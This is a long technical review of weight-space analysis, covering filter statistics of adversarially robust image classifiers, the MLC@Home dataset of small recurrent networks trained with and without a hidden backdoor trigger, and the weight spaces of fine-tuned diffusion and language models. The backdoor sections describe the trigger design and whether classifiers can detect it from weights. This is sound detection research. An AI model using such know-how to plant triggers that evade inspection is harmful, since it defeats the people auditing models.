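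These results fit the excess-capacity explanation from the first study. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that adversarial training is a harder problem and uses capacity that would otherwise degenerate. If so, the deep-layer difference reflects the difficulty of the problem, as the difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks seemed to. Ordinary ImageNet networks also had filters of exceptionally high quality by these measures, but they were not robust. Varied deep filters alone are therefore not enough to identify an adversarially trained network.

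*Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) cites a result that adversarial training leads to sparse, low-rank weights, which seems to contradict the finding about sparsity. Both can be true because Gavrikov and Keuper call a filter sparse only if all nine of its weights are near zero. They would not call a filter with eight zeros and one large weight sparse, even though most of its weights are zero.

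### Filters that look at one pixel

The first layer also differs between the two groups: ordinary networks had the usual mixture of edge and colour filters, while almost all the robust ones had many filters that compute a weighted sum of a single pixel's red, green and blue values, ignoring the eight surrounding pixels. *The Power of Linear Combinations* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2023) describes these as filters in which only the centre element is trained.

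PCA detects filters with only a centre weight because, after scaling, each has 1 or −1 in the middle and zeros elsewhere, whatever its original weight. All such filters therefore fall on two points in the score plot, while the edge filters of an ordinary network are spread out. Robust networks have more repetitive first layers than ordinary networks but more varied deep layers.

Gavrikov and Keuper report that the outlier vanished when they added filters from the second layer, and they conclude that it is confined to the first. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second layer has many more filters. In a standard WideResNet-34-10, the first layer has 3 × 16 = 48 filters and the second has 16 × 160 = 2,560, so the first would make up less than 2% of the combined filters. Adding the second layer would hide the difference even if that layer had a milder version of it.

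The first layer's divergence is also noisy because the layer has few filters. A dozen ordinary networks with 48 filters each would supply only 576. With 70 bins, the rough estimate used for the seed comparison implies that chance alone would produce a divergence of about 0.12, even if the robust group were unlimited in size, so the pictures of the filters are better evidence than the exact height of the first-layer peak.

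The robust models came from about 30 papers, so the finding does not depend on a single training run or research group. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022) shows that ordinary ImageNet networks with different architectures learn very similar first-layer filters. Architecture is therefore less likely to explain why the robust models' first layers consistently differ from ordinary ones.

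### How thresholding could remove an attack

Gavrikov and Keuper think that these filters work together with the ReLU that follows them to cut off small perturbations. Madry and colleagues had already described the mechanism in networks trained on MNIST digits. Suppose a filter passes on a pixel's value $x$ and the layer's bias subtracts a constant $\beta$. The output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\beta),$$

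which is zero for every pixel darker than $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the attacker can change each pixel by 0.1, a pixel of 0.3 ends up somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4, and the output stays at zero. The attack has no effect there. A pixel of 0.8 ends up between 0.7 and 0.9, so the output varies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the attack gets through. Thresholding protects only the pixels that are far enough below the threshold.

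The robust MNIST networks used only three of their 32 first-layer filters, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. This happened in two networks that started from different random weights. Thresholding pixels in this way is an obvious solution for MNIST, because nearly every pixel is close to black or white and little is lost. Photographs contain many intermediate values, so a threshold would discard more of the picture.

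For photographs, Gavrikov and Keuper's evidence is a set of activation images, which show a layer's output as a picture. They randomly selected some of the suspected thresholding filterbanks from one robust WideResNet-34-10, fed the network a picture of a cat with and without an adversarial perturbation, and subtracted one output from the other. The difference was blank where the perturbation had disappeared. These regions varied by filter, covering the cat in one case and the background or foreground in another.

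This shows that the filters can remove a perturbation from part of an image, but not that the network's robustness depends on them. Gavrikov and Keuper did not remove or alter any filter to test whether it does. PCA can't show whether it does either, because a threshold depends on the bias, or on a similar constant in a normalisation layer, and the weights they analysed include neither.

Filters of this kind could also help without any threshold. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$ can shift a filter's output by up to $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, by raising the pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. This maximum shift is $\epsilon$ for a filter with a single weight of 1, and $6\epsilon$ for an edge filter with three weights of 1 and three of −1. The edge filter's useful signal is the difference between neighbouring pixels, which is often small,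 so adversarial training might discourage edge filters because an attacker can easily outweigh that signal.

### Experiments that changed the filters

Madry and colleagues tried to build the features of their robust networks, including the thresholding filters, into other networks by hand, without adversarial training. A simple attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image, so thresholding filters are not enough to make a network robust, at least in the form they tried. Replacing these filters in a robust network and measuring what it loses would show whether they are necessary.

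The closest related experiment is in *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which reports that adversarially trained networks have smoother first-layer filters, with similar weights next to each other. The experiment smoothed the first layer of trained networks by adding to each weight a constant $\rho$ times the sum of its eight neighbours. With $\rho = 1$, an ordinary network's accuracy under a strong attack rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained network scored 40.3% under the same attack, so smoothing closed only about a fifth of the gap. Smoothing the adversarially trained network's first layer lowered its score to 33.7%.

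These results suggest that the first layer matters somewhat, but most of the robustness lies elsewhere or depends on several layers together. They are also hard to reconcile with the single-pixel filters. A filter with one large weight surrounded by zeros is about as far from smooth as a 3×3 filter can be. It passes fine-grained noise on unchanged, so any protection has to come from the threshold, whereas a smooth filter averages the noise away. The networks in the two studies may have become robust in different ways, but no experiment has compared them directly.

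Smoothness does not reliably predict robustness either. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, a 2025 study of networks with random filters, found that networks with learned, smooth filters were less robust than networks with random, rough ones. Smoothing the random filters made those networks even more robust.

Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024), in *First line of defense*, had more success with a hand-designed first layer. They used large filters, increased their number and added a pooling step that keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. They report robustness competitive with that of adversarially trained networks. A first layer designed for robustness can evidently provide much of it, but theirs looks nothing like the single-pixel filters.

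### What else differed between the two groups

The robust and ordinary models had the same architectures, but adversarial training was not the only difference between them.

Some of the robust models had extra training data. Gavrikov and Keuper's code repository lists source papers on using unlabelled images and images from generative models. None of the ordinary counterparts they trained received external data, even when the robust version had. More data could make filters more varied even without adversarial attacks, so it confounds the deep-layer result in particular. It is a less natural explanation for the single-pixel filters, which also appeared in the MNIST networks of Madry and colleagues.

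Gavrikov and Keuper's own ordinarily trained ImageNet networks performed poorly, so they used pretrained counterparts from timm, a public model library. ImageNet showed the smallest divergence, even though the timm networks had their own training recipes, which would normally be expected to add differences. The ImageNet models were smaller, averaging about two million 3×3 filters against nine million for the CIFAR models, and RobustBench tests them against attacks half as strong (4/255 instead of 8/255). Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that the apparent similarity reflects the smaller architectures and weaker robustness.

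Robust models are also less accurate on clean images, but this does not look like the main cause of the shift in filters. If it were, the shift should be largest where the accuracy gap is widest. Instead, the gap grows from about 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 to about 18 on ImageNet, while the divergence between the filters shrinks from 0.55 to 0.01. This comparison can't rule accuracy out, because it covers only three datasets, which differ in many other ways.

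The ordinary group also contained far fewer training runs. Many robust checkpoints shared an architecture for which there was only one ordinary network, so the comparison cannot show how much ordinary networks with that architecture vary.

The study left out the first layers of the ImageNet models because their filters are larger than 3×3, although Gavrikov and Keuper expected to find something similar there. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) had already compared such layers in three architectures. AlexNet's first layer has 64 filters, each 11×11. In the robust version they were smoother and less diverse than in the ordinary one, and many edge filters were black and white instead of coloured. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the images, the robust first layer's output stayed almost as smooth as before,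 while the ordinary one let the noise through.

Chen and colleagues measured roughness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights. With adversarial training, the average over the convolution layers fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.4 to 20.0. The ImageNet first layers also became simpler, but they still detected edges. Chen and colleagues limited the total size of the perturbation (an $\ell_2$ limit) instead of the change to each pixel, so the contrast may be due to the type of attack, the dataset or the size of the filters.

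### Does the signature hold in other robust models?

On MNIST, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found thresholding filters in a network trained against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel, but not in networks trained against attacks with a limit on the $\ell_2$ norm or the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes). This signature may therefore identify one kind of adversarial training and miss others.

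In the same study, the network with thresholding filters resisted attacks that follow its gradients but did poorly against attacks that use only its decisions. Thresholding makes the output flat in places, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow, so a network can seem more robust than it is. The number of such filters had no consistent relation to this effect or to performance. RobustBench includes an attack based on random search, which reduces the risk of overestimating robustness, but single-pixel filters still do not prove that a network is robust.

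Later work on photographs also suggests that the early layers differ, but it does not confirm exactly how. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* compared the average weight of each filter in the first two layers of three CIFAR-10 architectures. The averages were tightly concentrated in robust models and widely spread in ordinary ones. Averages leave out much of a filter's structure, since an edge filter whose positive and negative weights cancel has the same average as a filter whose weights are all zero.

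*Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) varied the strength of the attack during training, which is a better test of cause than comparing two groups of already trained models. The largest filter norm (a measure of a filter's size) in each of the first two layers rose steadily with attack strength in ResNet18, but not in WideResNet-28-10. Gavrikov and Keuper's scaling, which discards filter size, would have removed any such trace from either network.

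*EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit for robust vision models, shows the 7×7 first-layer filters of an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The detailed edge and colour patterns in the ordinary network's filters are largely suppressed in the robust network's. The toolkit can use PCA to reduce the number of filters displayed, but doesn't use it to compare the two networks.

The evidence is weaker that varied filters make a network robust. In a 2023 study, Gavrikov and Keuper froze the 3×3 filters of a small CIFAR-10 network at random values and let it learn only how to combine them. With 16 or 32 times the usual number of random filters, the combined filters were more diverse than those of an ordinary network. The network was about as accurate as the ordinary one on clean images but did slightly worse under a weak attack. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that diversity "only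 partially explains robustness".

None of these later studies repeats the comparison of PCA scores on newer robust models. The original filters are still available as *CNN-Filter-DB-Robust* (2022), a 16.1-gigabyte download with a file describing each model. Anyone could use it to exclude the models trained with extra data and check whether the deep-layer difference remains. However, measuring the variation among ordinary networks would require training more of them.

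## Small recurrent networks trained with and without a hidden rule

The robust and ordinary image classifiers differed in more than their training method, and there were too few ordinary ones to show how much such networks vary by chance. John Clemens built a dataset, *MLDS*, that reduces both problems. It contains 82,000 small networks with the same architecture. Half imitate five simple machines, and the other half imitate versions of those machines with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

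Clemens obtained so many networks by asking the public to train them. According to MLC@Home's *Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers' computers train the networks while idle, using BOINC, a system first created for the SETI@Home search for alien life. By July 2021, MLC@Home had more than 2,500 volunteers and 9,200 computers.

### The machines and their altered twins

The machines come from earlier work on computer hardware. *Learning Device Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Clemens, 2018) showed that a recurrent network can learn to imitate a computer peripheral from its inputs and outputs. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as memory, so its output can depend on earlier commands as well as the latest one. To make the training data, Clemens generated random sequences of commands, ran them through each toy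 machine and recorded the outputs, as MLC@Home's *Progress update* describes.

The five machines are called EightBit, SingleDirect, SingleInvert, SimpleXOR and Parity. MLC@Home's *Applying Data Science to Data Science* notes that networks learn some of them within a few passes through the data but have difficulty learning others even after thousands. The altered version of each machine behaves like the original, except that a specific sequence of three commands makes it invert its next three outputs.

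A tester who has the original machine for comparison could find such a short trigger fairly easily. With eight possible commands, for example, random input would contain the sequence about once every 512 steps. The dataset is useful mainly because the difference between the two sets of training data is small and exactly known.

Each network has four gated recurrent unit (GRU) layers followed by four linear layers, with 4,364 weights in total, including biases. Each point in the plots represents a whole network, so a cluster shows that some networks have similar weights overall, but not which layers make them similar. The downloads include every network's weights, so anyone could repeat the analysis on one layer at a time.

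### The first plots

The MLC@Home forum thread *Early peek at Dataset 1 results* describes the first analysis of the clean networks. Every network had reached the project's error threshold, so each imitated its own machine well. The project's administrator used PCA to reduce the 4,364 dimensions to two, and the plot showed a distinct cluster for each machine. Even the Parity networks, which were still rare, seemed to form their own cluster.

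Two components can be enough for this task because the centres of five clusters span at most four dimensions. The differences between machines must also have been large compared with the differences between runs on the same machine, or the leading components would have captured the differences between runs instead. The post does not give the explained variance, although a volunteer in the thread asked about it.

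The administrator also trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on 80% of the networks. It identified the right machine for 99.1% of the rest. This is weaker evidence of accuracy on Parity than on the other machines, because there were only about 230 Parity networks, against more than 9,000 for each of the others. A classifier could get every Parity network wrong and still score 99.4%.

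The post says that most of the errors involved Parity. At those counts, the test set would have had about 7,250 networks, of which about 46 were Parity, and the forest would have made about 65 errors. If most of these errors were Parity networks assigned to other machines, the forest misidentified at least 70% of the Parity networks. The administrator blamed the shortage of examples, which is plausible because the classifiers in *MLDS* later did well with 1,000 networks of each kind.

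Clean networks were harder to tell from backdoored ones. The administrator compared networks trained on one machine with networks trained on an altered version of it, and this time the two-dimensional PCA plot showed no separation, though classifiers could still tell the two groups apart. A volunteer had suggested t-SNE, a non-linear method for plotting high-dimensional data. The administrator instead used UMAP, which is similar but faster, and the resulting plot showed "some separation".

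The three methods gave different results on the same weights. The classifiers' result is the most convincing, provided they were tested on networks left out of their training data, as the random forest was in the five-machine test. Partial separation in a UMAP plot is weaker evidence, because UMAP can show apparent structure in noise. The PCA plot shows only that the difference was not visible on the first two components. It could have been clear on a later component, and the thread does not mention anyone checking those.

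A classifier can also succeed by combining many weak clues, even when no single component shows much. Suppose the backdoor shifts the average of each weight by 0.06 standard deviations. One weight would then identify the right group only 51% of the time. If the weights varied independently, all 4,364 together would identify it about 98% of the time.

In that example, the two groups' averages lie about four standard deviations apart along the direction of the shift. If the groups are the same size, the variance along that direction is about five times that along an ordinary direction. PCA would rank it first if no other direction had a larger variance. But trained weights tend to vary together, so other directions may vary more. If two of them did, a two-dimensional plot would not show the backdoor.

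### The published accuracies

*MLDS* reports the accuracy of several classifiers on each clean machine and its twin. One is naive Bayes, which estimates the distribution of each weight in each group and combines the evidence from all the weights as if they were independent.

| Machine | Accuracy of naive Bayes, clean against backdoored |
|---|---|
| SingleDirect | 100% |
| EightBit | 99% |
| SimpleXOR | 99% |
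| Parity | 61% |
| SingleInvert | 55% |

With equal numbers of clean and backdoored networks, guessing would score 50%. *MLDS* reports high accuracy for four of the five machines, but naive Bayes was accurate on only three. No classifier exceeded 71% on Parity, so the fourth machine must be SingleInvert, and another classifier must have done much better on it than naive Bayes.

A large gap between classifiers on SingleInvert would suggest that the trace there lies in combinations of weights. Naive Bayes considers each weight separately, so it can miss information that lies only in combinations, as can the distance that Gavrikov and Keuper used on filters. A decision tree can check the sign of one weight and then that of another.

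How hard a machine is to learn does not predict how easily its backdoor can be found. The *Progress update* lists EightBit and Parity as harder for networks to learn, and naive Bayes scored 99% on one and 61% on the other. SingleInvert was among the easier machines but had the lowest score in the table.

MLC@Home's July 2021 claim that clustering in weight space could distinguish networks trained on poisoned data from clean ones is broader than the published accuracies support. The successful methods were classifiers trained on many labelled examples of both kinds, all with the same architecture. Every backdoor also worked the same way, by inverting three outputs after a three-command sequence. Someone who receives a single suspicious network rarely has a thousand clean copies and a thousand backdoored ones to compare it with, and a classifier trained on one backdoor may not detect another.

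### What else could separate the twins

The classifiers may also have detected differences in training length rather than the hidden rule. The *Progress update* said the altered machines would probably be somewhat harder to learn, so the backdoored networks may have trained for longer. Longer training usually moves weights further from their starting values, which a classifier could detect. According to pianoman (2021), in *[TWIM Notes] Feb 8 2021*, a release note by the project's administrator, the archives include each network's training history, so it should be possible to match clean and backdoored networks by length of training and repeat the test.

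The software is another possible source of differences. Work on the clean networks was already under way when MLC@Home released the first batch of backdoored ones, and the project issued 47 versions of its software in its first year. Volunteers also used different operating systems and processors. *MLC@Home* (Clemens, 2021), a workshop talk, described machine learning as highly dependent on its environment and listed differences between networks trained on ordinary processors and those trained on graphics cards as an open question.

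If a change of software had shifted the weights in a simple way, naive Bayes should have detected it on every machine whose training spanned the change. Its score of 55% on SingleInvert is evidence against that explanation, at least for crude shifts. A direct test would be to see whether a classifier can distinguish two batches of clean networks from different periods. If it can, some of its success on the twins probably has the same cause.

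### Why the position of a weight could matter

It is surprising that these methods work on raw weights at all, because the order of hidden neurons is arbitrary. This is also true of recurrent layers. Leaving out the gates of a GRU, a recurrent layer computes its new hidden state from the current input $\mathbf{x}_t$ and the previous state $\mathbf{h}_{t-1}$:

$$\mathbf{h}_t=\phi(W\mathbf{x}_t+U\mathbf{h}_{t-1}+\mathbf{b}).$$

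Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the neurons. Replacing $W$ with $PW$, $U$ with $PUP^{\top}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ with $P\mathbf{b}$ gives the hidden state $P\mathbf{h}_t$, which holds the same numbers in a different order. If we reorder the next layer's columns to match, the network's outputs stay the same. A GRU layer has three sets of these weights, and we must reorder all three in the same way. The hundredth number in one network's row could therefore belong to a neuron whose counterpart is at a different position in another network's row.

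Starting every network from the same random weights would largely solve this problem. Neuron 5 would be identical in all of them at the start, and it would stay recognisable if training changed it only modestly. The weights of networks trained on the same data might then move in similar directions and form clusters even in a simple PCA plot.

It is unclear whether the networks shared their initial weights, because *MLDS* does not mention them or the random seeds. MLC@Home's public statements suggest that the initial weights differed. Clemens said in his talk that two networks that perform well "might have massively different weights", and the July 2021 notes describe clustering "despite the randomness" of training. But that randomness could also come from the order of the training examples or from differences between computers. The answer might be in the archives' README files, which describe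 the technical details of training, or in the client's public source code.

If the initial weights did differ, and those of all neurons in a layer came from the same distribution, no hidden neuron's position would be special. Neuron 5 and neuron 9, for example, would end up with the same statistics over many runs. A classifier could then rely only on features that do not depend on the order of the hidden neurons. These include the first layer's columns, which follow the same input order in every network, the biases of the final outputs, and the typical size of the weights in a layer, which is the same regardless of which neuron holds which weight.

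Even a small difference in weight size could produce most of the pattern in the forum thread. Suppose every weight averages zero and varies independently, but the spread is 5% larger in backdoored networks. A naive Bayes classifier that knew both spreads exactly would be right about 99% of the time, because the difference adds up over 4,364 weights. A PCA plot would not visibly separate the two groups, since both clouds have the same centre and one is only 5% wider. UMAP might partly separate them, because networks with smaller weights would lie closer to one another than to the rest.

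This is only a hypothesis, but it would be easy to test by comparing the total size of the weights in the two groups. A second test would be to randomly reorder the hidden neurons of every network, along with their connections, and retrain the classifiers. If their accuracy stayed the same, they were not relying on individual neuron positions. If it fell sharply, the networks probably shared the same starting weights, and the method would be unlikely to work on networks that other people had trained from different ones.

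The clusters in the first PCA plot are harder to explain if the networks did not start from the same weights. The machines can separate on two components only if the groups' averages differ; a difference in spread is not enough. The five machines respond to their commands quite differently, so the averages could differ for the input weights, the output biases or the mean bias of a layer. A hidden rule that applies only after one particular sequence might leave those averages almost unchanged.

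### One hundred random automata

Clemens added a set based on random automata to rule out a quirk of the five machines as the cause of the results. An automaton is a set of states with rules for moving between them. The administrator explains in *Dataset 3, what is it and when is it coming?* (pianoman, 2020) that each automaton has 16 states and accepts four commands. Fourteen states each produce their own output. The other two are hidden, and when the automaton enters one, it repeats its last output.

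The project generated 100 such automata and trained larger networks to imitate them. Each network has 136,846 weights, in four recurrent LSTM layers of 64 units and two linear layers. The LSTM is an older design similar to the GRU. As in the other sets, networks of the same design differ only in what they learned to imitate.

The best classifier in *MLDS* was right 46% of the time on these automata, where guessing among 100 answers would be right 1% of the time. Its accuracy can be roughly compared with the much higher results for the five machines by using a simple model in which the classifier's scores follow bell curves. In that model, a classifier that picks the right answer out of 100 in 46% of cases would pick the right one out of two about 95% of the time. By that rough measure, the trace of an automaton was easier to detect than the backdoor in Parity.

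The trace also seems to be spread over many weights, which would explain the decision tree's very low score. A tree checks one weight at a time and soon runs out of examples to divide, while other classifiers can combine weak evidence from thousands of weights. The arbitrary order of neurons should have been a greater obstacle here than in the smaller networks, because a layer of 64 units has about $10^{89}$ possible orderings. Either the networks shared enough of their starting weights to keep the neurons comparable, or the automata left traces that do not depend on the order.

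The project eventually trained 10,000 networks for each automaton. MLC@Home promised an updated paper when it announced the complete set in *DS3 Dataset of 1 million trained neural networks is available for download!*, and in August 2025 it still planned to revise the original. It also finished a set of image classifiers, with 50,000 networks for each of several clean and backdoored versions of the MNIST digits. Researchers could use these to test whether the contrast between PCA and trained classifiers holds outside recurrent networks.

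Clemens originally hoped to identify unknown hardware by training networks to imitate it and then examining their weights. In the abstract of his dissertation, *Neural Parameter-Space Classification And Applications to Hardware Explanation* (2025), he concedes that the approach is "less practical at scale" for that purpose, but argues that the experiments apply more broadly to explaining neural networks.

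## Many fine-tuned copies of one model, compared at the same layers

In *MLDS*, neurons at the same position in different networks may not have corresponded. This problem largely disappears when every network is a fine-tuned copy of one trained base model. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so row 40 of a layer's weight matrix describes the same neuron in every copy.

Suppose a base layer has two neurons with incoming weights (3, 1) and (−1, 2). Flattening the layer gives the point (3, 1, −1, 2). A fine-tuned copy might be at (3.1, 1, −1, 2), which is 0.1 away. A network trained separately could learn the same two neurons in the opposite order, giving (−1, 2, 3, 1). It can behave exactly like the base model, but its point is 5.8 away from the base model's. In a PCA of all three, this difference in neuron order would far outweigh the effect of fine-tuning.

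Separately trained networks therefore need their neurons matched before their weights are compared. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives three algorithms that reorder one network's neurons to match a reference network. One of them looks for the order that maximises the inner product, the sum of the products of corresponding weights (*DeepWeightFlow*, 2026). In the example, swapping the neurons raises the inner product with the base from −2 to 15. For real networks, the algorithm finds only an approximate solution. Without such matching, averaging the weights of two equivalent networks can produce a network that performs badly (*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, 2025).

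Reordering may not be enough for transformers, the design behind most language models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that small transformers trained from different random seeds learn features that match only after a rotation. It predicts that weight statistics will differ across seeds even when the networks have learned the same features.

### 65,000 personalised image generators

In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned about 65,000 copies of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. This is a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. They trained each copy on ten synthetic pictures of one person so that it could show that person in new scenes. The pictures were made from photographs in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with yes-or-no labels for attributes such as gender.

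To keep the number of weights manageable, they used low-rank adapters (LoRA). This fine-tuning method restricts the weight difference of a layer to a few directions by writing it as a product of two thin matrices:

$$\Delta W = BA.$$

The rank is the number of columns in $B$, which equals the number of rows in $A$. Dravid and colleagues used rank 1, so $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, such an adapter stores 2,000 numbers instead of a million. The text prompt influences the image through the cross-attention layers, and Dravid and colleagues trained adapters for only two of the matrices in each of these layers.

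They then joined each model's adapter matrices into one row of 99,648 numbers and ran PCA on all 65,000 rows. Each point therefore represents the change that fine-tuning made to one whole network.

Flattening an adapter in this way can place two adapters with the same effect far apart, because multiplying both $B$ and $A$ by −1 leaves $\Delta W$ unchanged but negates the flattened vector. The linear directions described below would hardly work if these sign flips happened at random, so the adapters were probably comparable, perhaps because they all started from the same values.

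### Which directions needed labels

PCA alone did not separate visible attributes from one another. When Dravid and colleagues moved models along the first component and generated images, the person's age, hair colour and hairstyle all changed. The second component changed gender and complexion, and the third changed age, complexion and facial hair. The models' scores on each of these components had a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and plots of one component's scores against another's were round, with no clusters.

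To find a direction for a single attribute, they needed the CelebA labels. They fitted a linear classifier to the models' scores on the first 1,000 components, which gave a boundary between, for example, men and women. The direction $\mathbf{n}$ perpendicular to that boundary, converted back into adapter weights, gives the edit

$$\theta_{\text{edit}} = \theta + \alpha\,\mathbf{n},$$

where $\theta$ is a model's adapter weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. PCA thus supplied the coordinates, and the labels picked out the direction.

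They tested the edits on models of 100 people left out of the training set. Because several models could depict the same person, this meant leaving out about 1,000 models. They generated images from the same prompts and random seeds before and after each edit, and compared the results with those from adding the attribute to the prompt and from Concept Sliders, which trains an adapter for each attribute from contrasting text prompts. The table shows how similar the face remained to the original, with higher scores for greater similarity.

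| Edit | Prompting | Concept Sliders | Direction in weight space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Chubby | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Narrow eyes | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

The edited images also matched the attribute's description best for gender and narrow eyes, and were a close second to Concept Sliders for "chubby". Participants in a 25-person study preferred the weight edits to Concept Sliders 72% of the time and to prompting 87% of the time.

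Changing the weights along a direction and looking at the result is a stronger test than a plot, because it shows that the direction controls the attribute rather than just correlating with it. The trace is not hidden, however, since anyone with one of these models could find out the person's gender by generating a picture.

The number of components also mattered. With only the first 100, the direction for "goatee" relied on misleading cues such as skin colour. With 1,000, the direction worked, but with 10,000 it also altered eye colour or clothes. These results come from comparing a few examples by eye.

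Capturing a particular person took more components than editing an attribute. Dravid and colleagues built models from a single photograph by adjusting only the component scores. With 1,000 components the person's appearance was inconsistent, while 10,000 gave a good balance and a similarity score of 0.64. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.69 with several pictures and 0.43 with one. The information that identifies one person is evidently spread over thousands of components, too many to plot.

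If most people with beards in the collection are men, the directions for the labels "beard" and "male" will overlap. This overlap shrank as Dravid and colleagues added more models.

### The universal weight subspace hypothesis

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, make a much broader claim. They argue that networks with the same architecture come to use the same few directions in each layer, largely regardless of their task, data or starting weights. They analysed more than 1,200 models, most of them public downloads. The main collections were:

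| Models | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, a language model | 500 | Adapters for one base model |
| Vision Transformers (ViT), image classifiers | About 500 | Public downloads |
| LLaMA3-8B, a language model | About 50 | Fine-tuned copies |
| GPT-2, an older language model | 177 | Public downloads, many of them fine-tuned copies |
| StyleGAN2, an image generator | 20 | Some trained from scratch, a few fine-tuned |
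| Generators of 3D shapes | 20 | Separate training from random weights |
| ResNet-50, an image classifier | 9 | Separate training from random weights |

For each layer, the method stacks the matrices of all the models. In its simplest form, it then runs PCA with each matrix row as a point and keeps enough directions to reach a chosen share of the variance. The 500 Mistral adapters each have rank 16, so they contribute 8,000 rows to each analysis. In the PCA of Dravid and colleagues, by contrast, each model is one point.

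They report that most of the information in the Mistral adapters lay in 16 or fewer directions in every layer. They present the variance mainly in plots, where it also falls steeply after the first few components for the ViT, LLaMA and GPT-2 models. In the LLaMA models, most components held less than 0.001 of the variance, but this figure is less informative than it looks because those layers have thousands of dimensions. If 4,096 components had equal shares, each would hold only about 0.00024.

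Three controls tested whether the leading directions matter for performance:

- **Leftover directions.** They rebuilt Mistral adapters from the components that ranked below the leading ones. These adapters did far worse than those rebuilt from the leading components.
- **Unseen models.** They projected the weights of ViT models onto 16 directions per layer, leaving out the first and last layers. Accuracy fell from 94.4% to 94.1% for models in the collection, and from 91.3% to 87.8% for five models outside it.
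- **Number of models.** They rebuilt adapters for nine unseen tasks and scored the text by its overlap with reference answers. The original adapters scored 73.7. The rebuilt ones scored 55.8 with directions from 50 models, 71.9 with 250 and 72.3 with 450.

These results are good evidence that copies of one model share useful directions, but weaker evidence that the directions are universal, because an unseen model may still come from the same base model as the others.

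In a Hacker News thread that lukeplato (2025) opened on *The universal weight subspace hypothesis*, a commenter called modeless objected that the "500 Vision Transformers" were fine-tuned copies of one base model, so their similarity was unsurprising. The list of models partly supports this, since many of the names begin with "vit-base-patch16-224", the name of a public pretrained model. The GPT-2 collection is also less varied than its size suggests, because more than half of the listed models come from one user's account and follow the same naming pattern.

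Kaushik and colleagues suggest on their project page that "architecture dictates geometry more than data does". For the fine-tuned collections, a shared base model would explain the result equally well. *Position* (2026), a paper about generating network weights, calls the discovery of shared subspaces "still preliminary".

### The networks that started separately

The claim that starting weights do not matter rests mainly on the smaller collections. The nine ResNet-50 networks were trained on very different images, including street-number digits, faces and medical scans. To test each network, Kaushik and colleagues built the shared directions from the other eight. The original networks averaged 81.0% accuracy on five datasets. Average accuracy was 77.9% when the shared directions kept 80% of the variance, and 56.7% when they kept 60%.

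However, this test covers only part of each network. It treats each grid of weights as a point, as Gavrikov and Keuper did, and PCA can't compress a 1×1 grid because it is a single number. Apart from its first layer, ResNet-50 has 16 layers with 3×3 grids and 36 with 1×1 grids. The reported sizes are consistent with compressing only the 3×3 grids, since the network has about 1.26 million 3×3 filters and the 80% setting uses 2.10 million scores, or fewer than two per filter.

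It is impressive that a network can work with so little information about each filter. The result also agrees with CNN Filter DB, which found similar components in most groups of networks. But this result does not show that separately trained networks combine their channels in the same way, and permutation symmetry makes those combinations hard to compare.

The 3D generators avoid this limitation because they consist of fully connected layers. But they are a weaker test in another way, because the published reconstructions used directions that came partly from the model being rebuilt, and kept 95% of the variance. Keeping that much guarantees a close copy of the weights on average, whether or not the models have anything in common. Even so, the average error in the generated shapes rose from 0.051 to 0.087, with large differences between models.

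### What centring removes and what it leaves

The choice of average to subtract affects what the leading components describe. Write copy $m$ of a layer as the base weights plus a change, $W^{(m)} = W_0 + \Delta^{(m)}$. The average over all copies is $W_0 + \bar\Delta$, and subtracting it gives

$$W^{(m)} - \bar W = \Delta^{(m)} - \bar\Delta.$$

Subtracting the average of the copies from each copy removes the base weights, $W_0$, and any change that all the copies share. Kaushik and colleagues use this in their theory, but they acknowledge that their algorithm centres differently. It subtracts one average row from every row, which leaves most of $W_0$ in place.

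For example, take a base layer with neurons (4, 0) and (−4, 0). Fine-tuning adds 1 to the second weight of each neuron in copy A and subtracts 1 in copy B:

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | (4, 1) | (−4, 1) |
| Copy B | (4, −1) | (−4, −1) |

The average of the four rows is (0, 0), so subtracting it changes nothing. PCA gives 94% of the variance to the direction (1, 0), which describes how the base model's two neurons differ. A and B have identical scores on it. The direction that separates them, (0, 1), gets 6%. If we subtract the average matrix instead, this removes the base weights, and (0, 1) holds all the variance.

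A steep curve for hundreds of fine-tuned ViT models could therefore mostly reflect the base model. Running the same PCA on the base model alone and comparing the curves would test this.

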